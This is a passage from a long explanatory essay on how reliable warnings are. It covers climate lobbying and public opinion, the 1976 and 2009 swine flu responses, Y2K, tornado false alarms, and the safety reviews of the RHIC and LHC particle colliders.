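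That suggests the coalition had influence but doesn't prove it, since officials often flatter their guests. The Senate had also voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, as Kyoto did, so it would probably have refused to ratify Kyoto whatever the coalition said.

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, provides the best estimate of what lobbying achieved. It estimates how much lobbying reduced the chances of the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

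Meng and Rode began with an online market where people bet on whether the United States would adopt such a system by the end of 2010. The market price gave a daily estimate of the probability. When it rose, the shares of some companies tended to fall and those of others to rise. They used these movements to estimate how much each company stood to lose or gain from the bill, and compared that amount with what the company had spent on lobbying. They then used a mathematical model of lobbying as a contest to estimate how much the spending had changed the bill's chances.

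Meng and Rode found that companies expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than companies expecting to gain. They estimated that lobbying, on balance, cut the bill's chances of passing from 55 to 42 percent. They put the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion, which implies that passing the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of damage. Companies on both sides together spent over $700 million on lobbying, far less than the expected harm to everyone else.

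The first steps of this method use real prices and spending records, but the last depends on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same bill without lobbying. The betting market was also small. Even on these figures, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from slightly over half to under half. Lobbying may well have defeated the bill, but Meng and Rode's estimate doesn't show that it did.

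### What moved public concern

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans for years whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, which is close to asking whether the coverage is scaremongering. The share who said it does rose from 31 percent in 1997 to 48 percent in 2010, although the scientific evidence had become much stronger.

The industry's campaign is a plausible cause of public doubt about climate change, and experimental evidence shows that such messages can work. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Their estimates of the agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw only a petition claiming that thousands of scientists reject the idea, and their estimates fell by about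 9 points. When people saw both, the two messages roughly canceled out. But participants read messages chosen by the researchers, on a screen and in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show how many people saw such claims in ordinary life or how long they remembered them.

In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied what caused real changes in opinion. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how worried Americans were about climate change between 2002 and 2010, then compared it with extreme weather, new scientific information, media coverage, the economy, and the actions of politicians and campaigners.

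Extreme weather had no detectable effect on public concern about climate change, and scientific information had only a small one. Concern rose and fell with the amount of media coverage, but coverage depended largely on the economy and what politicians were doing. Signals from political leaders about what to think, which researchers call elite cues, had the strongest influence. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke up about climate change and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills.

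Nine years of quarterly data give at most 36 figures, which is very few for separating the effects of so many causes, particularly when several changed at once. Between 2008 and 2010 the United States had a deep recession, a new president, a fight over the Waxman-Markey climate bill, and a scandal over emails stolen from British climate scientists, any of which could have reduced concern about climate change.

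In *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed the decline to the recession. They found that concern fell as unemployment rose, in both Europe and the United States. This is evidence that a mainly American campaign did not cause the whole decline.

However, *Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, 2017) used interviews with the same Americans from before and after the worst of the recession. It reported that people whose own finances or local economies had suffered did not lose more concern than others did. The evidence pointed instead to the influence of political leaders. Following individuals suits this question better than comparing national averages, though a recession could also affect people who only hear about it on the news.

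### Democrats and Republicans

If Americans take their views on climate from politicians, party identity may explain most of what people blame on oil companies. In the late 1990s, about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Most of the gap opened because Democrats became more convinced, which does not fit well with the theory that the industry talked people out of believing in warming. At most, the industry kept Republicans from becoming more convinced too.

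Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula made a similar argument in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), after analyzing more than 8,000 news stories. Coverage became more partisan as climate change became a bigger issue, and most of the political messages in it came from Democrats. They suggest that Republican voters may have concluded that climate change was a Democratic cause and turned against it without being persuaded by think tanks.

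The two explanations overlap, because politicians need both arguments and money. James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, argued in 2003 that the science was "far from settled" and brought up the supposed ice age scare of the 1970s, much as Raymond had. As of 2023, he had received $2.3 million from the oil and gas industry over his career, according to Supran and colleagues. But Inhofe also represented a state that produces a lot of oil and may have believed what he said, and the industry would have wanted to fund him in any case.

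The Republican Party's position was not inevitable either. John McCain, its presidential candidate in 2008, campaigned for a cap on emissions, but only eight House Republicans voted for the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill the following year. Industry money may have helped to change the party's position, and the party then changed its voters' minds. This effect would be hard to detect in opinion polls because it would look like party loyalty.

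### In court

Dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over climate change, and many accuse the companies of deception. So far the courts have ruled mostly on whether the suits may proceed. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that ExxonMobil won one early case, in which New York accused it of misleading shareholders about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. That case did not concern what the company told the public about climate science.

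Massachusetts has a broader case against ExxonMobil under its consumer protection law. In April 2025 a judge ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to hand over records, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state has since released internal papers that reveal more about ExxonMobil's deliberations.

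Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article hostile to the company, describes two of the state's disclosures. One is a 1992 paper on Arctic drilling, whose writers expected thinner ice to make offshore work "easier and less costly". At the time, Exxon was publicly stressing how uncertain the science was. The other is testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's algae fuel program. He said he had told the company that every clause of a statement in a press release about the program was "patently false".

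The state's lawyers chose these passages to help their case, so they may not be typical. The Arctic paper adds detail to what journalists reported in 2015. Weissman's testimony is more of a departure, because it concerns a promise to solve the problem rather than doubt that it exists.

The most important case is *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which the US Supreme Court heard on October 5, 2026. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor to pay part of the cost of coping with climate change. Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss Boulder’s* (2026) reports that the companies deny wrongdoing. They argue that federal law bars state courts from deciding who pays for pollution that crosses state borders, and the Trump administration supports them. The justices may also decide that it is too early to rule. Their decision, expected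 by summer 2027 according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, will not settle whether the companies deceived anyone.

At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to earlier suits against tobacco and opioid companies, calling it "chapter three". Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said that the companies could go on selling as much fuel as properly informed people wanted to buy. His argument assumes that informed people would have bought less. That is easier to believe of cigarettes, since a smoker who learns the truth can protect himself by quitting. A driver who learned the truth about gasoline in 1995 still had to get to work, and walking would have made no noticeable difference to the climate. If the companies' statements did increase emissions, they probably did so mainly by weakening support for laws that would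 have applied to everyone.

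## False alarms and the swine flu of 1976 and 2009

The warnings about leaded gasoline, CFCs and climate change proved right, but anyone can make warnings look reliable by choosing the ones that came true. Skeptics can cite the swine flu warnings of 1976 and 2009 instead. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. A pandemic did come in 2009, but it was much milder than the one governments had planned for, and critics accused drug companies of having influenced the warnings.

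### Fort Dix

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught influenza, and one died after a forced march. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but some had a virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the new virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency in charge of the response, and he later lost his job over that response.

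Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list the reasons scientists had for expecting a pandemic in 1976. Major epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle. Another theory held that dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years, and nearly 60 had passed since 1918. Scientists also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. These ideas all rested on a handful of cases, but people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Officials also had to decide quickly whether to order a vaccine, because manufacturers had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce the fertilized eggs in which they grew it.

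Sencer's agency recommended vaccinating everyone, arguing in a memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". On March 24 President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists, who agreed unanimously, although many felt he had already made up his mind. He then asked Congress for $135 million.

The cost rule supports this decision fairly well. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent. If it would have prevented only half the loss, the chance had to be above about 7 percent.

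### Making a vaccine and using it

One of the CDC's advisers suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it, because people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before that year's pandemic struck. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, whose laboratory developed the virus used in the vaccine, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

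By the fall, however, nobody had found a case outside Fort Dix. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and had concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. Making the vaccine in March was therefore much easier to justify than injecting it in October. Sencer and Millar defend the program overall, but they concede that the decision to begin immunization deserves "serious question and debate".

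By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people, but it seemed more common in those who had been vaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 cases, though it notes that later research has been inconsistent. A risk that small would have been worth taking during a pandemic, but there was no pandemic, and officials stopped the program on December 16. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

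Some critics had suspected a racket from the start. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group called the program alarmist, and two congressmen hinted that vaccine makers would collect huge profits. The skeptics were right that the danger was exaggerated. But the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, so they evidently saw the program as a risk as well as an opportunity. Ford was also running for election that year, and a New York Times article published after the program ended blamed "political expediency". Sencer and Millar regret that the president announced the program himself, because this made a medical decision look political.

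### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 a new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on June 11, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases.

WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a committee's review of the response to the 2009 pandemic, describes why experts were worried. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the actual death toll.

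Several European governments had signed vaccine "sleeping contracts" that would take effect once WHO declared a pandemic. A year later, governments were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts, and billions of dollars' worth of antiviral drugs lay unused in warehouses. Researchers later linked Pandemrix, one of the vaccines, to narcolepsy in some of the children and teenagers who received it.

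In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members came from 47 countries' parliaments. In the resulting report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the British politician Paul Flynn complained of wasted money, "unjustified scares" and secrecy that made it impossible to rule out the influence of drug companies. The Assembly adopted his conclusions in June 2010 by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010).

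### Advisers with drug-company ties

Most of the evidence about financial interests came from *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In 2004 WHO advised countries considering antiviral drugs for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, an influenza expert, wrote that guidance while Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting. Hayden said that participants had declared their interests to WHO at the 2002 meeting that led to the guidance, but WHO did not disclose them to readers.

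WHO had also kept secret the names of the 16 members of the Emergency Committee, which advised it on declaring the pandemic. Cohen and Carter identified three of them. One, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a flu vaccine and an antiviral drug. Critics noticed that in May 2009, a month before the declaration, WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". They suspected WHO had made a pandemic easier to declare so that the contracts would take effect.

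Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, answered in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010) that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second". She wrote that WHO had finished its new pandemic plan in February 2009, before anyone knew of the virus, and that she had told the public on the day WHO declared a pandemic that few people had died. She accepted that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry, and said it had withheld the committee members' names to protect the committee from outside pressure.

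Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a well-known critical study of the 1976 program, chaired the WHO review committee. It interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents, and found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had thought none serious enough to exclude them. WHO had also put off declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. But the reviewers criticized WHO for keeping the names secret, managing conflicts of interest poorly and changing its website without explanation, all of which had made people suspicious.

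WHO had set up this review of its own conduct. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the 29 reviewers came from the same roster of experts as the Emergency Committee, and that one of them, John Mackenzie, was the committee's chairman. Mackenzie later resigned from the review. Even so, the timing of the declaration is good evidence against the most serious accusation, because a committee working for vaccine makers would have had no reason to delay it.

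The evidence about the 2004 guidance is more troubling. The reviewers thought critics had underestimated how strongly public health officials want to prevent disease, and they were probably right about the officials' motives. But industry could still have selected experts whose sincere views suited it. The antiviral drugs were also less impressive than one would expect from the stockpiles. According to Cohen and Carter, a European regulator who assessed Tamiflu said its effects were clear "but not very impressive", and that trials had not shown that it prevented serious complications.

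### Counting the dead

By late April 2010, countries had reported about 18,000 laboratory-confirmed swine flu deaths. Most people who die of influenza are never tested, so the real number was bound to be higher. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) estimated it from death records in 20 countries. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, a review, gives the result as 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, or roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed count.

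Even this is low compared with ordinary influenza. *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics* (Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that seasonal influenza kills 290,000 to 650,000 people a year through respiratory disease. But ordinary influenza mostly kills the old, while 87 percent of the Americans who died in the pandemic were under 65. Simonsen and colleagues found that death rates in some countries in the Americas were almost 20 times as high as in parts of Europe, which may help explain why European politicians in particular thought WHO had invented the danger.

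The alarm over swine flu in 2009 was exaggerated but not false. Experts had spent years preparing for bird flu, which had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, and they were slow to adjust to a milder virus.

### What people remembered in 2020

When Covid-19 appeared, some people treated it as a repeat of 2009. Wodarg argued in widely shared videos in March 2020 that it was another exaggerated scare, but this time he was badly wrong.

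The memory of 2009 may have done more damage to preparations. France had about 1.7 billion protective masks in 2009, but little more than 100 million surgical masks in its central stock when Covid-19 arrived. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister who had bought masks and vaccine on a large scale, was ridiculed for years for wasting money. Her successors had good reason to avoid the same treatment, though the stock also shrank because responsibility for buying masks changed and many old ones were found to be unusable.

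It is much harder to say whether swine flu made ordinary people take the early warnings less seriously. Taiwan and South Korea had been through the same pandemic in 2009, and both reacted quickly in 2020. But they had also had frightening outbreaks of other coronaviruses (SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015), which probably made more of an impression than a mild pandemic.

### Four out of 88

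Two swine flu scares are weak evidence of how often warnings in general are wrong. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out for the European Environment Agency, which published their results in 2013. They collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted to a danger, by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each claim against reviews by scientific bodies.

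They concluded that only four of the 88 were false alarms:

- the 1976 swine flu program
- a 1977 American rule requiring a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' long reluctance to approve treating food with radiation to kill germs
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return in force

The danger was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still too uncertain to judge in another third. The rest included cases where regulators had taken no action, or where removing one risk would have created another.

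Four of the 88 complaints about overreaction passed a strict test for false alarms, which is a useful corrective to lists of supposed scares. Most of the 88 came from a few books that criticized environmental regulation. One concerned acid rain, which had in fact damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The result doesn't show how often warnings prove false, because nobody knows how many other warnings people gave in the same period.

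The test was also strict, counting a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were at least 67 percent confident that the danger did not exist. The first condition rules out some of the clearest examples of scaremongering. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Wakefield had also been taking money from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

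The second condition puts the burden of proof on people who think a danger is imaginary. For example, Hansen and Tickner classed the risk of brain cancer from mobile phones as undecided, but in 2024 a large review commissioned by WHO found no link. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are far rarer than missed ones doesn't follow from their evidence, because the European Environment Agency chose its missed alarms for the lessons they offered and didn't try to count them all.

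### Ehrlich and Simon

Perhaps the skeptics' best example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), which Hansen and Tickner's method would exclude. In it Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and the average person has more to eat. Ehrlich was a respected scientist and probably sincere, but the warning also made him famous and sold millions of books.

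In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to bet against Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

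The bet is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than the famine that didn't happen, though people often cite it as proof that he was wrong about everything. Metal prices rise and fall with the world economy, and economists who later checked every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them.

Ehrlich's defenders sometimes argue that his warning helped prevent the famine. New varieties of wheat and rice did greatly increase harvests in Asia, but plant breeders had started developing them long before the book appeared. Ehrlich had also written that the deaths would come in spite of any emergency program, so his forecast was wrong even if a program prevented them.

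### The prevention paradox and the millennium bug

As Ehrlich's defenders argue, a warning sometimes looks exaggerated because people acted on it and prevented the harm, an effect known as the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for a different problem, that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering little to each person in it.) But anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. One way to check such a claim is to look at what happened to people who ignored the warning.

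Vaccination can't explain why swine flu did not become a pandemic in 1976 or why the 2009 pandemic was mild. In 1976 roughly four out of five Americans, and nearly everyone elsewhere, were not vaccinated, yet the virus did not spread among them. In 2009 infections in the United States peaked in October, before most of the vaccine had arrived.

The millennium bug, or Y2K, is a harder case. To save memory, programmers often stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and telephone networks could fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, about a third of it in the United States, and much of the money went to consultants who had an interest in the alarm. Very little went wrong. The most serious known failure was in a screening program for Down syndrome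 in Sheffield, England, which miscalculated the risk for more than 150 pregnant women.

Programmers who worked on the repairs reasonably resent hearing that the danger was imaginary, since they had found and fixed thousands of real faults. But Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, and they had hardly more trouble than the United States or Britain. The same was true of most small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare. This was a real test of the warnings, because forecasters had said in advance that such places would suffer. The American government was worried enough to let nonessential embassy staff leave Russia before the new year.

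The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because Russia relied less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected. Italy's experience shows that a country could safely have spent much less than the United States did, at least once others had done the early work, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. The repairs to banking and billing systems were probably worth the money, but much of the search for faulty chips in elevators and factory machines probably was not.

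### Tornado warnings

In the fable, the boy who cries wolf teaches the villagers to ignore him. Real false alarms lead to wasted precautions, and they may do further harm in the same way, by making people less likely to heed the next warning.

Tornadoes offer the best evidence, since forecasters issue thousands of warnings and soon learn which were right. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The rate varies from place to place, and in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to test whether false alarms affected deaths and injuries from 1986 onward. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

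In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Most people overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are harder to get wrong than people's accounts of what they do in a storm. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and people who have never noticed the local false-alarm rate can hardly be reacting to it. It is still unclear whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that forecasters have become more reluctant to issue warnings, so they give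 fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

It is unclear how much of this applies to catastrophes. A tornado warning always comes from the same agency, and people find out within the hour whether it was right. Warnings about famine, influenza and computers came from different people with different evidence. Ehrlich's mistake is a good reason to distrust his next forecast but not a virologist's.

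### Warnings that nobody would survive to confirm

People have predicted the end of humanity many times and have always been wrong. This seemingly overwhelming record of false alarms would look the same even if some of the warnings had been well founded, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each received ten warnings of extinction, and each warning had a 10 percent chance of coming true, the inhabitants of about 349 planets would survive all ten. Historians on those planets would report ten false alarms out of ten, just as they would if all the warnings had been nonsense.

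Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence against the warnings, because if the warnings had been nonsense, all 1,000 planets would have survived. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but the dispute matters little when the risks are smaller. If each warning had a 1 percent chance of coming true, about 904 of the 1,000 planets would survive, and their inhabitants could infer almost nothing from having survived. Yet a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify very expensive precautions.

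The history of failed predictions can show that some kinds of people, such as religious prophets, have no special knowledge of the future, but not that the chance of extinction is too small to worry about. To judge that chance, people have to study the danger itself, including any near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. No war followed, but the incident strengthened the case of those who had warned that one could start by accident.

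## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth

Physicists have twice had to respond to claims that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The first collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, started up in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The second, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Many of the people who said the colliders were safe had a professional interest in running them, but as far as anyone can tell, they were right.

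### A letter to a magazine

In 1999 a reader, Walter Wagner, asked *Scientific American* whether the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue that this was not credible. He added that the collider might produce "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter, but explained why a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" either. According to Discover's *World Science Festival*, he mentioned strangelets to spice up an answer he found boring. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the lawyer Eric Johnson, notes the irony that a physicist started the strangelet scare while trying to calm fears of black holes.

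On July 18 the Sunday Times in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The next day Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, said there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *newspaper heightens collider fears*. He also asked four physicists to review the danger, including Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led an experiment at the new collider.

### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

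Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks. A strangelet would contain many "strange" quarks, a type that ordinary matter lacks. If it were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract the positively charged nuclei of nearby atoms, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how such a strangelet might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 meters in radius. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless.

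The second fear was that a collision would squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to form a tiny black hole, which might then slowly consume the Earth. The third was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, like water that has cooled below freezing without turning to ice. A violent enough collision might trigger a shift to a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

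The main argument against all three is that similar collisions already happen in nature without causing these disasters. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit planets, stars and one another, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* applies this argument to vacuum decay. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions caused vacuum decay, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues put the chance that the collider would cause it below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

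### Fast strangelets and slow ones

The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets. The Brookhaven reviewers pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But the Moon is nearly stationary compared with a cosmic ray, so any strangelet produced there would keep moving at high speed and probably break up. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might be left almost at rest, with a better chance of surviving.

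Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, tried to close this gap by considering rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a disaster at Brookhaven had to be below about 1 in 500 million per year of operation. But this limit fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm in a laboratory and decay before they reach a star.

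The Brookhaven reviewers therefore relied mainly on theory. A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted, the collider made one, and that lump had a negative charge. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely, especially the third, because a violent collision is a poor way to assemble hundreds of quarks into a lump. Two other physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, objected in *Nature* that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. But they found the limits from cosmic rays reassuring.

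### "A comfortable margin of error"

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to what the physicists had said about their upper limits on the risk, though he did not dispute the theory. The Brookhaven reviewers wrote in the first version of their report that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the yearly risk were as high as their limit allowed, running it for that long would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

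Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. Over the collider's planned ten-year run, the limit from Dar and colleagues allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the reviewers' revised report allowed for 60,000. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers, although this is the usual way to weigh a risk.

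Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below 1 in a million. He calculated that by the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone should be below about 1 in 10¹⁵.

He added that these were upper limits, and that the true risk could well be zero. Similarly, searching half a house without finding a burglar doesn't mean there is a 50 percent chance that one is hiding in the other half.

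After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the phrase about a comfortable margin and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original report, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to it.

### Physicists judging physicists

Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome, had been secretary general of Pugwash, an organization of scientists that works against nuclear war. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) complained that most of the colleagues he consulted seemed more concerned with public relations than with presenting the facts objectively. Some dismissed the matter with jokes, but insisted that biologists who altered genes needed outside oversight. He wanted one team to assess the risk impartially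 and another to try its hardest to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

Calogero also suggested a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in a trillion per year, far below the roughly 1 in 100 million chance that a giant asteroid will hit the Earth. Kent distrusted comparisons with asteroids, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die of natural causes. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Neither man thought the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. Calogero wrote that he had no serious concern, because he trusted the experts who said there was no danger.

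The American judge Richard Posner discussed the case in his book *Catastrophe*. "Social control of science cannot be left to the scientists," he wrote, according to The Harvard Crimson. He based his own calculation on a midpoint between a risk of 1 in 500,000 and one of 1 in 500 million. But these figures match upper limits that Dar and colleagues had calculated on different assumptions, so a number between them is not an estimate of the risk. Physicists made mistakes too. In The Harvard Crimson's *SAFE AT ANY SPEED*, the Harvard physicist Gerald Gabrielse answered Posner with the argument about the Moon, though Posner had already explained in the book why it might fail.

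### Black holes at CERN

The Brookhaven reviewers had ruled out black holes because gravity between particles is far too weak to form them. In 2002 the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that the more powerful LHC might produce them if space has extra dimensions, as some theories propose. CERN set up a safety group, and all but one of its members came from outside the laboratory, according to *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010). In 2003 the group accepted that the LHC might produce black holes, but concluded that they would evaporate before doing any damage. Physicists generally expect black holes to evaporate, but nobody has observed it.

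Some physicists still wondered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate, so CERN set up a second group in 2007. This time four of the five members worked at CERN. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole program of collisions about 100,000 times. However, black holes made by cosmic rays, like strangelets, would be moving fast. Although charged ones would stop inside the Earth, neutral ones could pass straight through.

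To deal with this, the group relied on a study by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was one of its own members. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are dense enough to trap even a neutral black hole. If such black holes existed and were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago. The group concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Opponents sued in several countries, but no court ruled on whether the collider was safe. John Ellis, a member of the 2008 group, told Cartlidge that there was no scientific reason for such reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the argument from cosmic rays always settles the matter. But the public has little reason to be reassured by a review when a reviewer says this.

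### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose that experts report a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the experts' argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

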